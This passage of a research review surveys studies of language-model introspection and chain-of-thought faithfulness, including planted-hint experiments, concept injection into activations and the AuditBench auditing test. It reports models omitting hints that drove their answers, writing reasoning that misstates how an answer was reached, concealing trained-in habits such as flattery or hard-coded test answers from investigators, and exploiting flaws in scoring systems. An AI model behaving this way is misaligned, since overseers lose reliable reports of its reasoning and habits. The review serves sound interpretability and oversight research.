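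The papers disagree about whether these pieces form a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for a single procedure, but they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into the helix for their sum, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, the helix was also less effective than a general-purpose compression of the activations. The evidence so far is consistent with many narrow rules using a shared periodic encoding of numbers, at least for addition. None of this could have been learned from the model's answers alone, which for Llama3.1-8B are correct 98% of the time.

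### Hints that the written reasoning omits

Haiku gave its explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have affected the sum. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text can affect what comes next. Researchers often treat it as a record of the computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% of them treated it this way.

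Experiments with planted hints began with Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Barez and colleagues recount that Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models gave reasons for whichever option they had chosen but never mentioned the pattern.

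Chen and colleagues extended this to models trained to reason in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint, worded more explicitly.

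Researchers can tell whether a model used a hint by asking each question with and without it. Suppose a model answers C without a hint, then answers B when told that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. The hint counts as used because the model switched to the hinted answer. This test is purely behavioral, and it can be wrong in individual cases because a model may choose the hinted option for some other reason. In Young's experiment, the average hint moved between 20% and 45% of a model's answers to the hinted option, which is too often for chance to explain most of the changes. Reordering the options did so only about 3% of the time, so those cases are much less reliable.

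The table shows how often the models acknowledged the other five hints they had used, according to two ways of judging the reasoning.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list it as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
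| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it through unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two judgments differ so much for the professor because the keyword method counts any mention of what the professor believes as an admission, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention an expert and then present the conclusion as its own. The measured rate of admission therefore depends heavily on what the judge counts as an admission.

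Sonnet judged that the models overall acknowledged 69.7% of the hints they used, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the gap to the more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Because the rates vary so much, neither study is a good guide to the rate for a model it did not test.

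In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as the models suppressing something they have recognized. Some of the gap may exist because final answers are short, but a user who sees only the final answer would miss the hint either way.

### Leaving out a cause

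Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can leave out a hint and still describe real steps. Any short account of a computation spread over thousands of activations must leave something out. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. But such texts often contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced them with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases in one setting.

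When they also sampled each answer 16 times, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once for nearly 90% of questions. They take this as a sign that single texts are often incomplete. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would also reach 89% after 16 attempts, and a reader normally sees only one. For hints in tags or visual markers, more attempts made little difference.

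An example from Lindsey and colleagues' paper, which Barez and colleagues describe, shows that a hint can influence a model's written reasoning while the reasoning misrepresents that influence. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the result was 4. Internal tracing showed that the model had worked backward from the 4 to find an intermediate value that would lead there. The model did use 0.8 to reach its written answer, but it had not calculated a cosine to get it.

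*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason. Sometimes the text alone reveals it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 but later adds the correct value, "the hypotenuse length of 13", which must have come from something outside the written steps.

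### Sub-answers computed during the reasoning

On some tasks, the written steps match the internal ones. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out the steps, including B = 5 and then A = 1 + 5, before the answer, A = 6. If a model had already computed the 6 while reading the problem, the written steps would play no part in producing the answer.

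The researchers trained linear probes to predict the values of A and B at every token and layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes on the problem's tokens predicted A with at most 17.9% accuracy. Once the model was writing its steps, the best probe was right at least 97% of the time. Results were similar in eight other models. In five of the nine models, the best accuracy before the reasoning was exactly 17.8%, which suggests those probes were only predicting the most common digit.

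The low accuracy beforehand is the more informative part of this result, because a model must have computed a digit by the time it writes it. For the simpler sub-answer B, the probes reached 29% to 67% before the reasoning began, so some information about B was already present.

Kudo and colleagues used patching to test whether Qwen2.5-7B drew on this early information. They replaced activations with those from a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the preceding text fixed. Replacing them at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem had almost no effect on the value the model later wrote for B. Replacing them at the same equation in the written reasoning could change that value to the one from the other problem. The final answer also depended mainly on the later written steps. In some other model families, the early computation had a weak influence on B.

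Kudo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is faithful in this setting, which they chose because it requires several steps. They cite work by Kyle Cox, who found that the answer could be predicted before the reasoning on tasks such as sports questions, but much less so on logical deduction. The hint experiments mostly use multiple-choice questions that a model may be able to answer without writing anything, so the two sets of results are compatible.

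Even here, only the order of the sub-answers matches. The text contains "2 + 3" and then "5", but doesn't show how the model gets from one to the other. If one of the steps were 36 + 59, the text could correctly show when the model computes 95 but omit the size estimate and last-digit lookup that produce it.

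## Reports of habits and knowledge acquired in training

Researchers could check Haiku's account of its addition only because they had traced the computation. It is often easier to train a habit into a model and then ask the model about it. The training examples have to show the habit without describing it, or the model could repeat the description.

According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues (*Tell me about yourself*, 2025) fine-tuned models on examples of broad tendencies, such as taking or avoiding risks. The models could then describe these tendencies fairly accurately, with no examples in the prompt. Either they had some access to their own tendencies, or training them to take risks had also trained them to describe themselves as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites later work by Bozoukov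 and colleagues that fits the second, simpler explanation. They found that a single vector specific to the tendency could capture the effect. Such a vector could make both risky choices and the word "risk-seeking" more likely, without the self-description depending on the choices.

### Choosing a condo for Macbeth

Plunkett and colleagues tested reports of numbers, which are harder to get right by association. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and the correct choice was the option with the higher score

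U = Σᵢ ωᵢ · xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the value of attribute i on a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and 50 for ceiling height, and two condos are otherwise equal. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A has 0.9 for area and 0.2 for height, and condo B has 0.5 and 0.6. A scores −72 + 10 = −62 and B scores −40 + 30 = −10, so Macbeth chooses B. The training example contains the two condos and the choice, but not the weights.

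After training each model on 50 examples per character, the researchers used new choices to estimate the weights it had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the learned ones.

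| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practicing reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that common sense about condos explains almost none of the later accuracy. Still, a correlation of 0.54 is modest, since the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights.

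Practice also improved GPT-4o's reports from 0.46 to 0.71 for 100 new characters, for whom it had learned no weights. This result is harder to interpret because common sense can guide both the choices and the reports. Some of the gain may also come from learning to use the scale, for instance by giving price a negative weight.

A report can be accurate without depending on the weights behind the choices, because training could produce one mechanism that makes the choices and a separate one that outputs matching numbers. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, credits this objection to Morris and Plunkett. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their experiments do not rule it out, and no comparison of choices with reports could do so.

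### Accurate choices before accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models to look for a shared mechanism. They trained Qwen3-32B only on choices, by adding a small set of new weights to every layer. At step 1,000, the model's choices matched the intended preferences well (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, though the model had received no training in reporting. Anyone relying on its reports at step 1,000 would have badly underestimated what it had learned.

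Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well but never learned to report them accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices.

To find out what had changed between the two steps, Atkinson and colleagues removed the added weights from successive groups of layers. They found the preferences five or six layers earlier in the later version. They suggest that the layers that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. A second experiment supports this. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers made its reports much more accurate than training all 40. Training only later layers did not help.

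They also looked for signs that choices and reports rely on the same weights. They taught one new character at a time to the early and late versions of the 32B model, which gave 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in the accuracy of their reports. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also restored much of the other. The inaccurate ones needed 8 to 12 times as many parts for the same effect.

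This is better evidence against two separate mechanisms than any comparison of answers. But the models that reported accurately were all built on the late version, and those that reported inaccurately were all built on the early one, so another difference between the versions could have contributed. Within the early version alone, similarity correlated only weakly (0.20) with how accurately the model reported each character's preferences. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method cannot show whether an individual model's report is grounded in its choices.

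The delay also does not occur in every model. In Gemma-4 31B, accurate reports emerged along with accurate choices or not at all. Qwen3-32B's early reports were much better when the researchers let it reason before answering, so the low score at step 1,000 depends partly on how they asked. But a model that reasons might try out some choices in its text and infer the weights from them, which an outsider could also do.

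### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested directly whether an outsider could do as well:

1. Give Llama 70B a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and record its answer, say "Fuji".
2. Fine-tune Llama on questions about its own answers, such as what the second character would be ("u").
3. Fine-tune GPT-4o on the same kind of questions about Llama's answers.
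4. Ask both models about Llama's answers to new kinds of prompts, without letting them reason in writing.

Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, although more capable, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o's answers. More examples hardly helped a model predict the other model's answers, and accuracy leveled off at about 35%.

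The comparison uses only text, so it is behavioral evidence of privileged access. Both models had learned from the same kind of record of Llama's behavior, so Llama's advantage suggests that it used something the record did not contain. In another test, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its behavior on other prompts. Without further training in self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

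Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, computing "Fuji" internally and then extracting the second letter. This would explain why the models could not predict the length of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they cannot compute a long text before producing the first token. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user (74.5% correct versus 76.5%).

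If self-simulation explains the result, the privileged access is real but limited. Llama can run its own computation, while GPT-4o has to approximate it. Running the computation does not require a separate process that monitors it, which Singh and colleagues require for strong introspection. A nearly identical model might also predict Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself. In the study of grammar judgments, a model's own answers showed no advantage when compared with those of close relatives. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) still describes privileged access in language models as debated.

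### Guessing one's own temperature

The disagreement is partly about what should count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies softmax. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the first token is about 55 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5 and about 4 times as likely at T = 1.5.

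Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and answered "HIGH". These answers meet their definition of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. Gemini also described how it wrote a poem, claiming to have read it aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this description to imitation of human writers, and it does not meet their definition.

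Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare the temperature example to showing people a thermometer reading and asking whether they have a fever, where a correct answer would not be introspection. The researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual or "crazy" sentences at many temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Other models judging the same sentences did as well as the model that had written them.

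However, none of the models did better than chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki et al., 2026) overstates this result when it says that an outside model can infer the temperature. Because every model failed, the test is also weak evidence about whether the writer has an advantage over an outside model. In principle it could, because it could compare the tokens the software picked with its own predictions for those positions, but the models gave no sign of doing so.

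Song, Lederman and colleagues would count a report as introspective only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They cite Binder's study as evidence of privileged access. But they also let the third party prompt the model, and anyone who can prompt Llama can get the answer "Fuji" and read its second letter. Taken literally, their definition would exclude Binder's main result too.

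### Planted habits that models do not admit

Self-reports would be most useful for finding habits that nobody has noticed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built for this purpose. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 habits, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained not to disclose it. Another language model investigated each version using ordinary chat and usually one extra tool. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses was correct.

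The investigator found the habit in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a helper model to generate many varied prompts. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped on some models but lowered success on those with the stronger training against disclosure.

The models rarely admitted their habits, so these successes are mostly not self-reports. An investigator can observe some habits, such as flattering everyone, in ordinary conversation. Much of the gain from the best prompting tools came from models that had learned their habit from documents describing it. On models trained on demonstrations, with the stronger training against disclosure, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

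The results also depend on how well the investigator used each tool. For a model with the habit of passing off hard-coded answers to test cases as real solutions to programming problems, an internal tool found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator did not work out what they meant. A low success rate therefore does not show that the activations lacked the information. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing prompting with internal methods without using an investigating agent.

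Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known habits in hundreds of models and trained one small set of added weights, the adapter, that makes such a model describe its habit when asked. In their tests on AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that uses the model's internals. But the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for prompting, only about one point below the adapter.

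The adapter may mostly bring out information the models already have. In Qwen3-14B, adding a single trained vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. But when Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models without the planted habits, those models often reported habits from the adapter's training. Another model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in the system used to score its answers. It reported 16 of 52 with the adapter and 2 without, but even with the adapter it never reported that it was trying to get high scores.

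Planted habits are also easier to study than accidental ones, because researchers know what the correct report is. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and trained adapters to report whether fine-tuning had made the models more or less willing to comply with harmful requests. The adapters generalized to new models and new kinds of request. The researchers first had to test every model on 1,523 prompts to get the correct answers for training.

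## Reports of concepts injected into the activations

Researchers can check a model's report about a trained habit because they know what they trained. They usually don't know what a model is representing at a given moment, so they can't check a report about it in the same way. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by adding a known concept to the activations of Claude models during a conversation and asking the models whether they detected anything.

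### Injecting "bread"

The experiment has five steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and save its activations at the last token before the answer. Subtract the average activations for 100 other words, which leaves a steering vector for bread.
2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the model's answer.
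4. Ask "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about.
5. Repeat the conversation without the vector.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged the text of the answers. A trial was a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming the right concept. This order was required because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own output that something is wrong.

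Lindsey tested 50 words at many layers and injection strengths. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so chance cannot explain the difference.

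An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors before 20 questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the models did not say yes more often. A vector for bread might also make the model more likely to mention bread, even if it had to claim to detect a thought about bread to do so. Lindsey therefore gave Opus 4.1 another way to mention the concept, telling it to talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

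The explanation in the prompt matters, though. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
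- Internality: this dependence does not run through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not just turn the state into words.

The fourth is the least obvious. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates neurons that make it output "love". The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because that is now the most likely next word. The sentence is true and depends on the model's internal state, but the model need not have represented anything about that state before producing the last word.

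Conversation alone cannot show whether a model's self-reports are grounded in its internal states. The training text contains many accounts of people examining their own thoughts, so a model can easily confabulate a similar account. Changing the prompt changes both the text and the activations, so a researcher who sees a different answer cannot tell which change caused it. Injecting a concept changes the activations but not the text. The evidence still comes from the model's output, which is informative only because the researchers know what they changed.

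Lindsey uses the yes/no question to test the fourth criterion. A vector for bread pushes the output toward "bread", not toward "yes", so an extra step of processing has to connect the two. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found a metacognitive representation. The rest of a successful answer may be invented. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", and the experiment does not test whether that description is accurate.

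### A word the model did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments used prompts that did not mention injected thoughts. The model read a sentence, such as "The book fell open to page 217", and had to give the first word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in the answer for it, for example with "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

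When Lindsey added the bread vector at the sentence's tokens, before the answer, Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the vector afterward, at the question about the answer, did not have this effect. The visible conversation was the same in every case, so the model must have used its activations from before the answer rather than only checking how well "bread" fits the sentence.

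The experiment provides evidence of grounding by getting the model to say, wrongly, that it chose the word. Its invented reason resembles the explanations of the students Nisbett and Wilson studied, who gave sensible accounts of choices that had other causes. Injections had the strongest effect slightly over halfway through the network and little effect at the layer that worked best in the experiment on detecting thoughts. Lindsey infers that the two experiments involve different mechanisms. Lindsey's experiments provide no evidence that the models have a general ability to inspect themselves, though they might have one.

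### Changing the prompt instead of the activations

A model could also pass Lindsey's main test by responding to anything unusual, whether in the text or in the activations. Singh and colleagues tested for this by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and put sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" in the prompt. They used open models because outsiders cannot change Claude's activations.

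At first the models could answer only that there had been an injection or that nothing had happened. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B reported a fair share of the real injections and rarely reported one on ordinary trials, but they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers added a third answer, for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two manipulations apart. Llama was near chance and favored "injection", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B had detected hardly any injections even with two answers.

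This result seriously weakens the case for treating success with two answers as a sign that a model can distinguish its internal states from its input. It is weaker evidence that models cannot make the distinction. Gemma's switch to "nothing happened" looks more like a new default answer than confusion between two kinds of manipulation. The choice of layer may also matter. Singh and colleagues used each model's most accurate settings, which all placed the injection between layers 2 and 8, although the Llama model has 80 layers. A vector added that early passes through nearly the whole network, much as an extra word in the prompt would. They acknowledge that some prompts probably produce almost the same activations as an injection, in which case no model could tell the two apart.

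Lindsey had found that Claude models have some ability to keep an injected concept separate from the text they read. With the concept's vector added over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, the models could often repeat the sentence correctly when asked to, and name the concept when asked what word they thought of. But these were separate requests, and the models never had to say where the concept came from.

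### Detecting something without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald asked whether the models have any access to which concept was injected. They tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and named the right concept in 13.9%. The figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 30 to 50 trials without one.

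The models' wrong answers suggest that they did not have even partial access to the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words with no clear connection to the injected concept. If the models had partial access, an injection of "whiskey" should at least have produced other drinks.

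Three further experiments also separate detecting from naming:

- Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the concept word. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by up to 11.4.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen's detection hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
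- They noted when the names appeared. Wrong names came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

A simple explanation fits all three. The model detects something unusual and then guesses the concept, and if the injection continues while it writes, the vector may eventually push it toward the right word. If so, the correct names in Lindsey's successful trials add little evidence of introspection, and the case for introspection depends on the model's "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected concept.

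At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at layers where it said yes more often about itself, an injection made it agree 29% of the time, in one setting, that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At those layers, it always said yes more often to the real question than to these controls. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models do introspect, but that much of the raw detection rate comes from a tendency to say yes to questions of this kind.

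### Labels computed from activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) looked for introspection without injecting anything. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. For sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", they measured how far the model's activations pointed in a chosen direction. One direction came from a probe for moral violations, and others were the main axes along which the activations vary. They turned each measurement into a label, 0 or 1, showed the model many labeled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, the researchers took success as evidence that the model could monitor those activations.

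The input-only classifiers of Singh and colleagues are the main reason to doubt this. Given only the model's initial word vectors, these classifiers usually matched or beat the model on the main axes of variation. On the moral direction, the model may only have learned to sort good deeds from bad ones. When the researchers shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, the new direction no longer matched anything meaningful in the text, and the models' accuracy fell close to that of always giving the more common label. This drop does not prove that the models lack access to their activations, because a direction fitted to random labels may be too faint or irregular to learn from examples.

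In 2026 Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues applied the same method to beliefs. They gave a model evidence that contradicts a fact, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" could be read from its activations across the layers. They sorted this measure, called Belief Dominance, into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from 30 examples. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the initial vectors for the names "France" and "Rome".

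| Accuracy | Llama 3-70B, true answer | Llama 3-70B, false answer | Gemma 3-27B, true answer | Gemma 3-27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common level | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier on two names | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The comparison shows that the labels are partly predictable without any information about the model's processing of the conflict. It does not show that the classifier is the better learner, because the classifier learned from 450 examples. The models' own results were weak, and for the false answer they scored lower than they would have by always choosing the most common level.

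Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations by writing new sentences that score high or low. But a model can do this by writing a kind sentence or a cruel one, so Aoki and colleagues made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, computed from a probe on its activations, and had to raise the score without knowing what the score measured. In tests on reviews with Llama and Qwen models, the probe's output rose over time whether the researchers rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or gave random scores. Across four models and three datasets, a few settings showed significant control, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

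### Features that hold back a "yes"

These controls show that a correct answer may not depend on the model's access to its own activations. When concepts are injected, the text is the same on every trial, so a correct answer must depend on that access, but what kind of process connects the injection to the answer is an open question. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced this process in Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts, adding each concept's vector at layer 37 of 62.

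They found two groups of features, taken from a second network as in the study of Haiku's addition. One group, the gates, makes the model more likely to answer "No". The gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection grows, even if the vector points in the opposite direction. The other group, the evidence carriers, contains hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers. Each responds to particular kinds of injection; features for geological terms, for example, respond to an injection of "granite". Together, the evidence carriers reduce the gates' activity.

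Interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues set 200 gates back to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. With nothing injected, setting the gates to their quiet level made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. The features that most favor "Yes" had no such effect.

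The researchers also tested whether the model responds only to vectors that point toward agreement. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered a report, and so did its exact opposite. If a single direction explained all the reports, at most one of the two would have triggered a report.

Training strongly affects how often a model reports an injection. Among the stages of OLMo-3.1-32B compared, reliable detection first appeared after the model had been trained to prefer some answers over others. Earlier versions reported injections about as often, or more often, when there were none. Removing the direction behind refusals from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.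 A low detection rate in an ordinary test may therefore be due more to the model's reluctance to answer "yes" than to a lack of information.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues listed ten words in the prompt, added a vector at one of them or at none, and asked the model which position had changed. They read the answer from the logits of the first output token. This method needed neither a second network nor a judge. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. However, on trials without an injection, the Llama model still named a position 37% of the time.

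Zou and colleagues identified 32 attention heads in each model that affect whether it reports a change, and one or two in a later layer that affect which position it names. In one test, they copied the 32 heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the later heads' run about 38% to 40% of the time, and the position from the 32 heads' run only 3% to 5% of the time. When they reset the 32 heads to their normal state, the models mostly answered "none", even when the later heads still encoded the position.

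They also reply to the objection about anomalies, arguing that the models do not respond to just any disturbance. Random vectors of the same length almost never led to the right position, with accuracies between 0% and 7%. Putting the concept word itself in the list, with no injection, did not work either. The comparison with random vectors is uneven, because the researchers searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located best but did not select the random vectors. But Lindsey saw a similar difference without such a search. Random vectors needed a greater strength than concept vectors to have any effect on Opus 4.1, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

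This need not conflict with the finding that models cannot tell which concept they have received. A model could respond to some concepts more than others without identifying them, just as a smoke alarm responds to some kinds of smoke more than others without identifying what is burning.

### Changes and signals that models do not report

Models do not detect every change to their activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters by zeroing, scaling, replacing or adding noise to parts of their activations while they answered standard benchmark questions. The models' reports separated real changes from sham ones with an AUC of 0.5007, no better than chance. In the two models Ferrara examined most closely, a linear probe on the activations detected changes with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave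 the same yes/no answer every time but expressed less confidence after a real change, so its confidence separated real changes from sham ones with an AUC of 0.647. A researcher who recorded only its yes/no answers would have missed this, as with the small model that always answered YES to logic questions.

After fine-tuning on 400 examples of injected directions and 400 sham trials, the same Qwen model identified all 100 new injections and all 100 sham trials. The architecture therefore does not explain the untrained models' failure, though such training may build a new mechanism.

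The opposite risk is that a report is correct only as long as nobody intervenes on the activations. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, an October study, Tang, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned small models to report the activation of one of their own neurons while reading a text. The reports were accurate on new texts. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, reports about neurons in late layers often didn't change to match, which means the models had been predicting the value from something correlated with it. The researchers call this causal bypass, and they fixed most of it by also training the models on overwritten values.

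Their comparison also shows a limit of all the injection experiments, because a model could detect injected vectors perfectly and still be unable to report states that arise in normal use. In the models trained on both kinds of value, the attention heads that carried the natural signal only partly overlapped with those that carried the overwritten one. To establish that a model's report is based on an internal state, researchers need the report to be accurate on natural values and to change accordingly when they alter the state.

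### Whether behavior could ever be enough

Singh and colleagues argue that no behavioral experiment can establish introspection in the strong sense, not even one that injects a vector and then examines only the model's answers. Whether they are right depends on what counts as introspection.

| What introspection requires | Definition | Can injections and answers establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate report that the state helped to cause | Comșa and Shanahan | Yes |
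| Access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data | Binder and colleagues | Yes |
| Accuracy, grounding and internality | Lindsey's first three criteria | Yes |
| Also a representation of being in the state | Lindsey's fourth criterion | Only indirectly |
| A separate process that takes the model's own computation as its object | Singh and colleagues | No |

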